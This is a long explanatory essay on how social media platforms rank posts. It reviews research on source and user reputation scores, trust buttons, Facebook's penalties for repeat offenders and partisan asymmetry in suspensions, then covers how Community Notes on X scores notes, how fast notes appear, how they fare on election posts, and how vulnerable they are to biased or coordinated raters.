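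Some ranking choices are more open to abuse than others, even though, as Ovadya rightly says, leaving the ranking alone is also a choice. Anyone can check whether a feed is in chronological order, but a user can't easily tell why a language model classified a post as showing "biased evaluation" of the facts. Piccardi's result is also weaker evidence against bias than it sounds, because two parties' supporters could warm to each other by the same amount even if the model demoted far more posts from one side than from the other.

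Ovadya proposes leaving the decision to a citizens' assembly, a representative sample of the affected public that hears from experts and interested parties before it makes a recommendation. France has used one for climate policy, and South Korea has used a similar process for nuclear policy. He trusts neither the companies nor elected politicians with the decision, since both have an interest in who gets attention, and he accepts that an assembly might reject bridging. An assembly could settle the broad aim, but it would still need experts to turn "less hostile" into a set of weights, and a platform with users in a hundred countries would have to decide whose assembly to follow.

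Ovadya would enjoy choosing his own ranking, but he opposes user choice as a complete solution because people who like partisan attacks could choose feeds full of them, and politicians would still gain by supplying the attacks. He would let users choose only among rankings that all include some bridging. The case for limiting users' choices this way depends on how much rankings change what politicians and journalists write. None of these experiments measured that, because they changed only what a few thousand readers saw and left the rewards for writers unchanged.

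## Can reputation scores for users and news sources improve ranking?

The rankings in those experiments mostly scored posts by their text or by readers' reactions. A platform can also score a post by where it came from. Reputation weighting gives more reach or voting power to users or sources with a better record. This is appealing because nobody can check every post, but most of the accounts and websites behind the posts already have a record.

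A reputation score can belong to a news source, a user or a single post. One score for a news site covers thousands of articles, but the site's best and worst work get the same score. A score for a user also covers people who never link to news. A score for a single post is the most precise, but someone has to produce a new one for each post, often after many people have seen it.

### Rating news sources

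Paid experts can score news sources. At NewsGuard, a rating company, journalists and editors score websites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as accountability and financial transparency, and a site needs at least 60 to count as reliable. Its list covered 3,765 sites in late 2019, according to *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2020). Such a list always lags behind new websites, and people who distrust journalists have little reason to trust it.

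In *Fighting misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested whether ordinary people could judge how trustworthy news sources are. In two surveys of about 1,000 Americans each, participants rated their trust in 60 sources, which included mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that publish invented stories. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average ratings from one survey, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column weights the parties equally.

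| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The parties disagreed about mainstream news but agreed about the worst sites. With the parties weighted equally, every mainstream source but one scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake one, and the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Some of that correlation comes from the choice of sources, because it is easier to tell a national newspaper from a hoax site than to rank two newspapers. Rand thinks the method is promising for demoting very bad content but less useful for finding the best.

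A source's trust score depends heavily on whose ratings are counted. In January 2018, Facebook planned to count ratings only from people who already knew the source. Suppose 100 people rate a hoax site. The 95 who have never heard of it give it 1, and its five regular readers give it 4. The average is 1.15 if all the ratings count and 4 if only the readers' do. Pennycook and Rand found that leaving out people unfamiliar with a source made the crowd's ratings much less accurate. But counting everyone would also give a low score to a good local paper that few people know, so they suggest showing raters sample articles first.

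Raters might also try to rig the ranking. In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2019) told half of their participants that social media companies would receive the ratings to help with ranking. Those participants gave more partisan ratings, but they were just as good at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. This is reassuring about individual bias but less so about organised campaigns, which a platform could hinder by choosing the raters itself instead of accepting volunteers.

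Crowds can also rate individual articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, participants judged articles by their headlines and opening lines. Facebook supplied 796 links for the study, many of them widely shared or suspected of being false, but the researchers first dropped 299 because neither the headline nor the opening made a factual claim. Quick crowd ratings would be hard to apply to links like these.

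### Sites with a politically mixed audience

Bhadani and colleagues wanted a signal of quality that needs no raters at all. They had records of the websites that 6,890 Americans visited between 2016 and 2019, along with each person's position on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat (1) to strong Republican (7). They measured the political diversity of a site's audience by its variance:

**diversity = average of (visitor's position − audience's average position)²**

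If a site's five visitors are at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the average is 4 and the diversity is 2. If they are at 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7, the diversity is only 0.16.

Popularity was almost useless as a guide to quality, since the correlation between a site's audience size and its NewsGuard score was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Audience diversity had a correlation of 0.38 with the score after adjusting for which way the audience leaned, which accounts for about 14% of the remaining variation in reliability. This relationship was much stronger for sites with mostly Republican visitors, where a rise of one standard deviation in diversity went with about 13 more NewsGuard points, compared with about 3 for sites with mostly Democratic visitors.

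The researchers then added diversity to a standard recommender, which suggests sites that people with similar browsing habits visit. The standard version recommended less trustworthy sites than people had visited on their own, while the version with diversity recommended more trustworthy ones. The version with diversity predicted people's visits slightly less accurately, but the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The gains in trustworthiness were largest for people who visited the least trustworthy sites.

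However, this test used old browsing records, and the recommenders could only reorder sites each person had already visited. Nobody saw the recommendations, so the study didn't test whether people would click on them. Like bridging-based ranking, the method rewards appeal to both sides, but it measures appeal by visits to a site rather than approval of a post, so a reader disgusted by an article counts as much as one who trusts it.

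### Scores for users

Twitter has long given its users reputation scores. Its co-founder Ev Williams mentioned a hidden score for every user in an interview that Search Engine Land reported. He would have liked to publish the scores, but he agreed with his interviewer that people would game them.

The code that X has published since then lists a component called "tweepcred", which calculates users' reputations with PageRank. Google developed PageRank to judge web pages by the links that point to them. Applied to followers, in simplified form, it works like this:

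**score = a small fixed amount + sum of (follower's score ÷ number of accounts that follower follows)**

A follower with a score of 100 who follows 50 accounts adds 2 points. A fake account with a score of 1 that follows 2,000 accounts adds 0.0005, so a thousand of them add only half a point. This makes bulk-bought followers nearly worthless, although someone who controls many accounts could have them follow one another selectively. The blogger pashanomics writes in *Twitter Algorithm Review* that the code also divides an account's score by up to 50 if it follows more than 2,500 others but has few followers.

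PageRank measures standing, so a famous conspiracy theorist with famous followers would score highly. The result for websites gives little reason to expect popular accounts to be more accurate. People could also buy standing on Twitter. Narayanan's analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute found that the 2023 code multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers' posts by between 2 and 4, whatever the posts contained. X has since rebuilt its ranking, so these adjustments may no longer apply.

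### "Trust" and "distrust" buttons

Users could instead build a reputation through other people's judgements of their honesty. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons in six experiments with 951 people on imitation platforms. They thought that likes give people no reason to share accurate posts, because false posts earn as many likes as true ones.

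In the first, 106 Americans reacted to 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true and half false. The researchers measured how well each button separated the two:

**discernment = share of true posts that got the reaction − share of false posts that got it**

The subtraction was reversed for "dislike" and "distrust". The new buttons averaged 0.127 and the old ones 0.047. "Distrust" scored highest, at 0.156. People also used the new buttons more often.

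The second experiment tested whether expecting such reactions changes what people share. Another 288 participants decided whether to share each of the same posts, and some then saw how others had reacted. The reaction counts came from the first experiment, though participants believed they were live. Those who saw "trust" or "distrust" counts shared true posts 18 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap was about 8.5 points for people who saw likes or dislikes, and about the same for people who saw no reactions. Participants did not share less overall.

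A third experiment used 40 posts that both parties had trusted to a similar degree. The gaps were smaller, at 10 points with trust and distrust counts, 4 with likes and dislikes, and 1 with no reactions.

The effect on beliefs was weaker, though three of the four experiments that measured beliefs found an improvement. At the end, participants rated each post's accuracy from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, the average error was 47.2 points for those who had seen trust reactions and 50.6 for those who had seen likes. Someone who answered 50 every time would have an average error of 50, so neither group did well.

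A more serious problem is that every participant got feedback from a mixed panel of Democrats and Republicans who had no connection with them. On a real platform, most reactions come from a user's own followers, who may trust a false post because it fits what they already think. In an echo chamber, a "trust" reaction might only signal that the user belongs to the group. A platform could avoid some of this by counting trust only when it comes from both sides, but Globig and colleagues did not test that.

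People can also protect a reputation that the platform displays. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment and reduce engagement* reports that, in a simulated feed, credibility information and a stated norm against spreading misinformation improved people's judgement and reduced their engagement with false posts. Both measures rely on people not wanting to look unreliable, so they should work best on those who care what strangers think of them.

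### Mixing credibility into the ranking

A platform with a credibility score still has to decide how much it should count. The simplest method is a weighted average:

**final score = (1 − w) × engagement + w × credibility**

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on credibility. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Post | Engagement | Credibility | Final score, w = 0.2 | Final score, w = 0.5 |
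|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry rumour from a site with a bad record | 0.90 | 0.20 | **0.76** | 0.55 |
| Eyewitness post from a new account | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Report from a reliable newspaper | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | **0.75** |

Giving credibility a weight of 0.2 leaves the posts in the same order as ranking by engagement alone, so a platform could truthfully announce that credibility now counts for a fifth of the score without changing the order of these posts. The newspaper overtakes the rumour at a weight of 0.3, and the order reverses completely at 0.5.

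How much engagement the platform loses depends on how far people scroll. If a user reads only the first post, a weight of 0.5 means they see a post with an engagement score of 0.6 instead of 0.9, a loss of a third. If they read all three posts, the platform loses no engagement, but they still see the rumour later.

The new account has no record, so the example gives it a middling credibility of 0.5. If the platform gave new accounts zero instead, the eyewitness would score 0.375 at the higher weight and rank last, below the rumour. If it gave them a high score, a banned user could regain credibility by opening a new account.

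Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, designed a version for outsiders who can see the order of a feed but not the scores behind it, such as the maker of a browser extension. Their software looks for the order with the lowest cost:

**cost = α × total places moved − credibility the reader is expected to see**

Swapping the first and third posts moves each by two places, for a total of four. A large α keeps the feed close to the platform's order, and lowering it lets credible posts move up. Posts near the top count for more because readers in the model have a fixed chance of stopping after each post.

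Here the credibility score belongs to the post and combines ratings from X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, with a judgement by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which compares the post with news articles. The AI's judgement counts as much as ten human ratings. If it judges a post accurate and only two people have rated the post, both as misleading, the score is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. After 90 ratings, 81 of them "misleading", the score falls to 19 ÷ 100, or 19%. The AI therefore largely decides a new post's score, and its judgements were far from perfect. On claims that PolitiFact had checked, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed falsehoods and false alarms, was 79%.

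To test the method, Bayiz and colleagues built 500 artificial feeds of 50 posts, sorted by likes, for each year from 2021 to 2024. They compared the results with the best trade-off possible for someone who knew the original scores. For readers who see about five posts, the method came within 4% of that ideal on both engagement and credibility. For readers who see about 20, the gap was larger but at most 7%.

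The figure of at most 7% measures only the engagement lost by not knowing the original scores. The total engagement a platform gives up for credibility depends on α, and can range from nothing to the amount lost by sorting the feed by credibility alone. The test also differs from a real feed. Every post in the data had attracted at least one proposed note, likes are a crude stand-in for X's predictions, and people had already rated the posts, whereas a live feed has to rank most posts before anyone has rated them.

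### Does past behaviour identify future spreaders?

A reputation is useful for ranking only if past conduct predicts future conduct. Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, tested this on two Twitter datasets about Covid-19 from 2020 and 2021, one in Italian with about 52,000 users and one multilingual with about 130,000. They sorted the reshares by time, ranked users by their behaviour in the first 80%, and checked who helped spread links to very low-rated news sites in the last 20%.

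One of their scores adapts the h-index, which academics use to measure influence. A user has an h-index of 5 if five of their low-credibility posts each got at least five reshares. One viral post therefore can't produce a high score. The researchers calculated the index for each fortnight and gave the latest fortnight and the previous running score equal weight:

**new score = ½ × old score + ½ × latest h-index**

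A user with fortnightly values of 4, 6 and 10 would score 4, then 5, then 7.5. A machine-learning model that combined this score with others, such as how many low-credibility posts a user had reshared, did slightly better overall. The table gives the share of later low-credibility reshares in which an account this model had ranked highest was either the author or the resharer.

| Highest-ranked accounts | Italian data | Multilingual data |
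|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 42% |
| 10 | 46% | 47% |
| 100 | 62% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 82% |

Past behaviour predicted future behaviour very well, at least on one subject over several months, as one would expect if a few accounts do most of the sharing and keep doing it. Demoting ten accounts would not necessarily halve the problem. The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the accounts' removal, but some of their followers would find the same stories elsewhere.

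Reshares in which both the author and the resharer were new, which the model couldn't have anticipated, made up 2.9% of later reshares in the Italian data and 4.8% in the other dataset. These figures may understate how much new accounts matter, because they exclude reshares in which only one of the two was new. They also come from a period when known spreaders had no need to start again under other names, which they might do if a low score began to reduce their reach. The results are more encouraging for honest newcomers, since the trained model worked nearly as well on shorter histories and weakened only when it had just 30 days of data.

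Some of the accounts that the models ranked highest also shared plenty of reliable news. The ranking measures how much dubious material an account spreads, not what fraction of its posts are dubious. Penalizing everything such an account posts would therefore demote accurate posts too. Verdolotti and colleagues recommend using the rankings to help human moderators decide what to review, with a right of appeal, rather than to punish accounts automatically.

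### What happened when Facebook penalised repeat offenders

None of the experiments and simulations above changed a real feed. Twitter used reputation scores on its live platform, but its published code doesn't show how the scores affected false claims. The best evidence from a live platform concerns Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders, and it comes from outsiders who had no access to Facebook's viewing data.

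Facebook reduced the reach of pages, groups and websites that repeatedly shared claims its fact-checking partners had rated false. In 2021 it extended this to individuals, ranking all of an offender's posts lower in other people's feeds, not only the false ones (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*). A Facebook employee told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger the penalty.

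*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* estimates the effect from public data on likes, shares and comments, comparing periods when an account had at least two recent strikes with its other periods. The median fall in engagement per post was 31% for 138 groups. For websites, the median fall in engagement per article was 41% in one set of 275 sites and 47% in another set of 168. Groups whose administrators had publicly complained about the penalty lost 16% of their engagement in the following month.

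Facebook did not assign penalties at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. For example, a group might collect strikes during an unusually active period that was about to end anyway. But the researchers knew about only some of the strikes, so they probably counted some penalised periods as normal, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

The penalties seem to have had little long-term effect. Total engagement with the offending groups did not trend downward during 2021. Engagement with the offending websites did fall from mid-2020, but it fell similarly on Twitter, which had no such partnership with fact-checkers. Among the groups that had complained, about 10% of links went to low-credibility sites both before and after the notice, and the drop in posting, from 14.4 to 11.9 posts a day, was not statistically significant.

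The rules may explain some of this. Group administrators could cancel a strike by deleting the false post, but the post might already have spread widely by then. A group that shared one false story every 100 days would never have had two strikes within 90 days. The researchers suggest keeping half a strike after a deletion and adding a rule that covers a longer period, such as four strikes in 360 days, which would catch that group on its fourth story.

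### Do penalties fall unfairly on one party?

Conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more often. Reason reported that JD Vance attributed the difference to political bias. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) confirmed the difference but questioned whether political bias explains it.

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them supporting Trump and half Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether fact-checkers or politically balanced panels of ordinary people rated the sites, and still far more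 when only Republicans rated them.

A rule that ignores politics can therefore produce very unequal results. Suppose every low-quality link carries a 1% risk of suspension:

**chance of suspension = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of low-quality links**

Someone who shares five such links has a 4.9% chance of suspension, and someone who shares twenty has an 18.2% chance. When the researchers applied this rule to their real users, it suspended 2.41 times as many from the Trump group, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*. The ratio is below four, probably because some people share hundreds of these links but can be suspended only once.

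Twitter's actual ratio was 4.4, compared with 2.41 in the simulation. The simulated rule doesn't fully explain the actual ratio, but the difference isn't evidence of bias, because Twitter also suspended people for other offences and the 1% risk was only an illustration. Mosleh says the analysis does not rule out bias. His co-author Rand adds that the study covered politically active users in one period, so the finding may not hold for conservatives in general.

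The Republican-only panels are the best answer to the possible objection that the quality ratings are themselves slanted, and data from X offer some support. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that Community Notes, which requires agreement among users who normally disagree, flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They found no meaningful surplus of Republicans on X that could explain the difference.

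Comparing a reputation system's mistakes on each side is a more useful test of its fairness than comparing the number of penalties, which can't settle the question because the two sides may behave differently. Bhadani and colleagues did this for their recommender by counting how often the diversity signal pushed a trustworthy site out of people's recommendations, and found no consistent difference between left-leaning and right-leaning sites. NewsGuard decided which sites were trustworthy, so someone who rejects its ratings will also reject the test. A platform could repeat the test with ratings from voters of the party that feels wronged, and publish how often its penalties hit sources those voters trust.

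## Do Community Notes slow false posts, and can their ratings be trusted?

Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders depended on a small number of professional fact-checkers. X instead relies on volunteers, who write and rate corrections called Community Notes. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter began the system in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch, and started showing notes to all its American users in October 2022. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people worldwide had written or rated at least one note, according to the updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025).

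### How a note gets onto a post

Volunteers mark a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). Software then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula:

**predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

The software infers each person's viewpoint, a positive or negative number, from the ratings alone. When a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The viewpoint term therefore captures support that a rater's politics would predict, and the helpfulness term captures the rest. According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, a note qualifies if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. X also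 applies several other checks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overall average is 0.2, no rater is especially lenient or strict, and each rater's viewpoint is either +0.5 or −0.5.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from raters at +0.5 | 30 of 30 | 14 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings from raters at −0.5 | 0 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 75% | 70% |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.3 | **0.5** |
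| Note's viewpoint | 1 | 0 |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (0.5 × 1) = 1 for one side and 0.2 + 0.3 − (0.5 × 1) = 0 for the other, which matches every rating exactly. Note A fails on both helpfulness and viewpoint, although more people liked it than liked Note B. Another hundred helpful ratings from the side that already likes it would not change either score. For Note B, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for everyone, and the note passes.

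X also makes notes wait until enough people have rated them. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out that X's software in effect gives every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to start with:

**final helpfulness = helpfulness before adjustment × ratings ÷ (ratings + 9)**

Note B, with 40 ratings, scores 0.5 × 40 ÷ 49 = 0.41 and just passes. With 20 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.34 and stay hidden. It would need at least 36 ratings to appear. This helps keep X from showing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also keeps good notes off posts that few volunteers see.

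X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. Much of what researchers know about the program comes from this data.

### How raters earn influence

According to Community Notes' published documentation, X scores notes in two rounds, and the second includes only people who have made at least ten ratings and have a "rater helpfulness" score of at least 0.66. Truong and colleagues say this filter removes people whose ratings keep conflicting with the final decisions on notes. If the score were just the share of ratings that matched those decisions, someone with 13 matches out of 20 would score 0.65 and be excluded, and one more match would bring them back.

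Community Notes weights raters by reputation, but they earn that reputation by predicting agreement, which is different from being right. Suppose a volunteer correctly rates a hundred notes about a disputed election as helpful, and raters on the other side reject them all. The notes stay undecided, so the volunteer probably gains little influence from them. The system also has no outside check, because raters' influence depends on which notes succeed, and the raters themselves determine that.

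Even so, the notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on health. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes on Covid-19 to be accurate.

### What happens after a note appears

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated how posts would have spread without their notes by comparing them with a blend of similar posts. From March to June 2023, reposts after a note appeared were 46.1% lower than this benchmark and likes were 44.1% lower. Views fell by less, so the people who still saw the posts had become less willing to pass them on.

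Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, found a larger effect. They tracked the reposts of 237,180 English-language posts for which volunteers had proposed notes between October 2022 and June 2024. X had shown a note on about 15% of these posts. The researchers paired posts that had notes with similar posts that didn't, then compared how far reposting slowed in each group:

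**effect = (noted posts' reposts after ÷ before) ÷ (matched posts' reposts after ÷ before) − 1**

Notes reduced reposts by an estimated 61.2% relative to the matched posts. For example, if reposts of the matched posts fell from 100 an hour to 50 as they aged, and those of the noted posts fell from 100 to 19, the effect would be 0.19 ÷ 0.50 − 1, or −62%. The estimated effect grew from −36.3% in the first hour after the note appeared to −67.4% in the twelfth.

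The gap between 46% and 61% comes mostly from the different periods studied. Chuai's team found that notes became more effective over time, and Slaughter and colleagues report that Chuai's estimates for March to June 2023 ranged from 46% to 55%. Neither team could assign notes at random, so something else may have slowed the noted posts, such as a newspaper debunking a rumour at about the time its note appeared. But the two teams used different methods and got similar answers, and Chuai and colleagues say their result is broadly in line with randomized tests that Twitter ran during the pilot.

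The notes reduced reposts by almost the same amount among left-leaning and right-leaning users (62.5% and 62.6%). The effect was also about the same for people who had seen a lot of misinformation and people who had seen little, which is encouraging because most ways of reducing misinformation work worst on those who see the most of it. The notes worked somewhat less well on political and health posts and on posts from accounts with many followers. They reduced reposts by 68% among people who had never interacted with the author and by 59% among those who had. An echo chamber might account for that difference, but a 59% drop doesn't suggest that people who had interacted with the author routinely dismiss the correction.

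Chuai and colleagues attribute the fall to users' choices, since X's published code does not demote posts that have notes. That is probably mostly right, but the algorithm could indirectly cause some of the fall. X ranks posts by predicted reactions, so if a note puts people off reposting, the algorithm may show the post less.

Notes also lead authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold, which X showed, with posts whose notes scored just below it, which X did not show. The notes in the two groups were nearly identical in quality, but the odds that an author deleted the post were 94.3% higher when the note appeared. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports another team's finding that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes. The figures differ partly because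 one measures odds and the other measures probability, but a gap remains after conversion. If 10% of authors deleted their posts anyway, the Rochester estimate would raise this to about 13%, and Chuai's would raise it to about 18%. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026), a press release about the Rochester study, attributes the deletions to reputational pressure.

There is less evidence on whether notes change what people believe. Twitter's own survey during the pilot found that people who saw a helpful note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. In *Trust the crowd* (2026), an experiment using claims about homelessness, crowd corrections lowered confidence in false claims as much as expert corrections did. Both measured belief around the time people read the correction, so neither shows whether the effect lasts.

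### Late notes and missing notes

A note can only prevent reposts that haven't happened yet:

**cut in total reposts = share of reposts still to come × effect of the note on them**

Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced total reposts by 14.9%. A note that cuts later reposts by 61.2% would have about this effect if a quarter of the post's reposts were still to come when it appeared (0.25 × 61.2% ≈ 15%). In their data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts with notes received half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours. Only 13.5% of the notes appeared during the first half of the spread. The researchers calculate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. Notes that appeared after 24 hours made no significant difference to the total.

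Most of the delay in showing a Community Note seems to come before anyone writes it. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined notes that X showed between January and March 2025. The median delay was 4 hours 47 minutes from when the note was written and 15 hours 17 minutes from the original post. Writing notes sooner could therefore save more time than rating them faster, which could save a few hours.

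Most notes never appear. Of the notes that called a post misleading, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X had shown 12.0% and raters had rejected 2.8%. The other 85.2% had too few ratings from people with different viewpoints for a decision. Truong and colleagues found that the share of notes X shows fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Ordinary users can ask for a note on a post, but by March 2025 volunteers had proposed one for only 12.5% of the posts users had asked about. Most of those posts had drawn only one request.

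Chuai's figures allow a rough estimate of how much notes reduce reposts across the site. X showed notes on 36,082 of the 237,180 posts, which prevented about 430 reposts per noted post, or 15.5 million altogether. The full set of posts received 431 million reposts, so notes reduced the total by about 3.5%. This estimate is too low for false posts alone, because volunteers also propose notes on accurate posts, but it is too high in that it leaves out false posts for which nobody wrote a note.

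### Do corrections drive people back to their own side?

People who are corrected may feel embarrassed or angry and retreat to sources that agree with them. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging*, which studied 7,733 Twitter users whose posts had been corrected, either by another user's reply linking to a PolitiFact article or by a Community Note. The researchers collected 712,948 tweets with news links that these users posted before and after the correction, and measured how many cited a source from the other political side.

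Before the correction, that share had been rising by about a quarter of a percentage point a week. Immediately after a critical reply from another user, it fell by 1.0 point, reversing about four weeks of increase. After a Community Note it rose by 0.27 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +1.4, so the note may have had no effect. The interval narrowly excludes a drop as large as the one after a critical reply. People who received notes also tweeted about more varied subjects afterwards, but this effect was tiny and faded within weeks.

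The comparison doesn't show why notes did less harm. Kim and colleagues found that the replies and notes differed in toxicity, sentiment, readability and speed, so politeness, rather than agreement between the two sides, may explain why notes did better. The people who received notes may also have differed from those who received replies. Citing an opposing source is an imperfect sign of openness, since many people link to the other side's newspapers to attack them.

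The study covers the people who wrote the corrected posts, a small group compared with the readers. Chuai found that people on both sides repost less after a note appears, which is some evidence that readers don't react defensively either, but none of these studies measured what readers looked at next.

### Elections and other divisive subjects

Requiring agreement from both sides should make notes rarest on the subjects that divide people most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this with nearly 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from around the world. They first checked what the software's viewpoint numbers represent outside the United States. They estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries, including Japan, Brazil, Germany and Poland, based on which members of parliament each account followed. In all 13, the viewpoint scale matched the country's main political divide. In the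 United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative viewpoint numbers, and 95% of those on posts by Democratic members had positive ones.

They then compared notes about four elections with all the notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that X showed | All notes that X showed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
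| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation did much better, at 39%, since most people dislike being cheated, whatever their party. X showed a note on 3% of Elon Musk's posts that had drawn proposed notes, and on fewer than 0.1% of such posts from Kamala Harris's campaign.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system "systematically" under-moderates polarizing posts. Their figures show that notes on such posts are less likely to appear, but this could be because volunteers write weaker notes about elections, for example by attacking an opinion or a prediction that nobody can check. If so, X would be right to show fewer of them. To settle this, someone would have to judge a sample of the hidden notes and their posts.

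At least some of the hidden notes deserved to appear. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), describes a rumour that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. The claim was false and easy to check, but it went viral and contributed to a belief that someone had rigged the race. Volunteers wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because the raters could not agree.

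Agreement across viewpoints is also a large part of why people accept the notes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) analysed more than a year of notes data and found that people across the political spectrum seem to trust them. It also concluded that the features that make the system credible limit its effectiveness on polarizing subjects. If X required less agreement across viewpoints for notes on election posts, it would show more corrections, but more of them would look partisan to the people they were meant to persuade.

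### Biased and dishonest raters

Measuring how often the Community Notes algorithm makes mistakes requires knowing how helpful each note really is. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters whose qualities they had set themselves, then ran X's published algorithm on the simulated ratings. When everyone rated every note and there were no political camps, the algorithm worked very well. It held back 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

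Real volunteers rate only a small fraction of the notes. With ratings as sparse as X's, the software held back more than 40% of the helpful notes in every setting the researchers tried, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful. Both kinds of error increased when raters mostly chose notes from their own side, and decreased when they chose notes from the other side.

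The 80% figure sounds worse than it is because the simulation counts a note as unhelpful if its true helpfulness is below X's threshold. A note at 0.39 is therefore an error even if every word is true. The medical professionals' 97% rating suggests that X is not publishing large numbers of false notes. The simulated failure to show helpful notes is easier to believe because it fits the many undecided notes in the real data.

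Truong and colleagues also simulated dishonest raters, who knowingly mark down good notes. When about 12% of all raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the system published none of the helpful notes. The reputation filter removed most of these raters when their share was below 12%, but above that they had shifted the overall consensus so far that the filter no longer flagged them as unusual. Groups of 5% to 20% could also suppress the notes of one political side.

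About 605,000 people rate or write notes in a typical month, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, so 12% of them would be more than 70,000 accounts. An organised campaign that large would be hard to hide, but one could dominate the ratings in a small country or on a narrow subject with far fewer accounts.

Coordinated raters might also push a bad note onto a post. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Stanford and X, estimates that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold for display. The estimate covers only the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together, predicts which notes are likely to lose their status, and holds provisionally successful notes back for a time to collect more ratings. The researchers say X has since added defences against the weakness they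 found, but nobody outside X has measured how well these work. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, which gave them unusually good access to the system but also an interest in presenting it as secure.

### The supply of volunteers

Community Notes relies on volunteers to write corrections, most of which never appear publicly. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that about 40,000 people write at least one note each month, and that this number has been stable since 2024. By comparison, more than 250,000 people edit Wikipedia each month. Since 2024, 1% of note writers have written 36% of the helpful notes.

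New note writers have become less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. X could replace those who left while it was opening the system to new countries, but it has now opened it everywhere.

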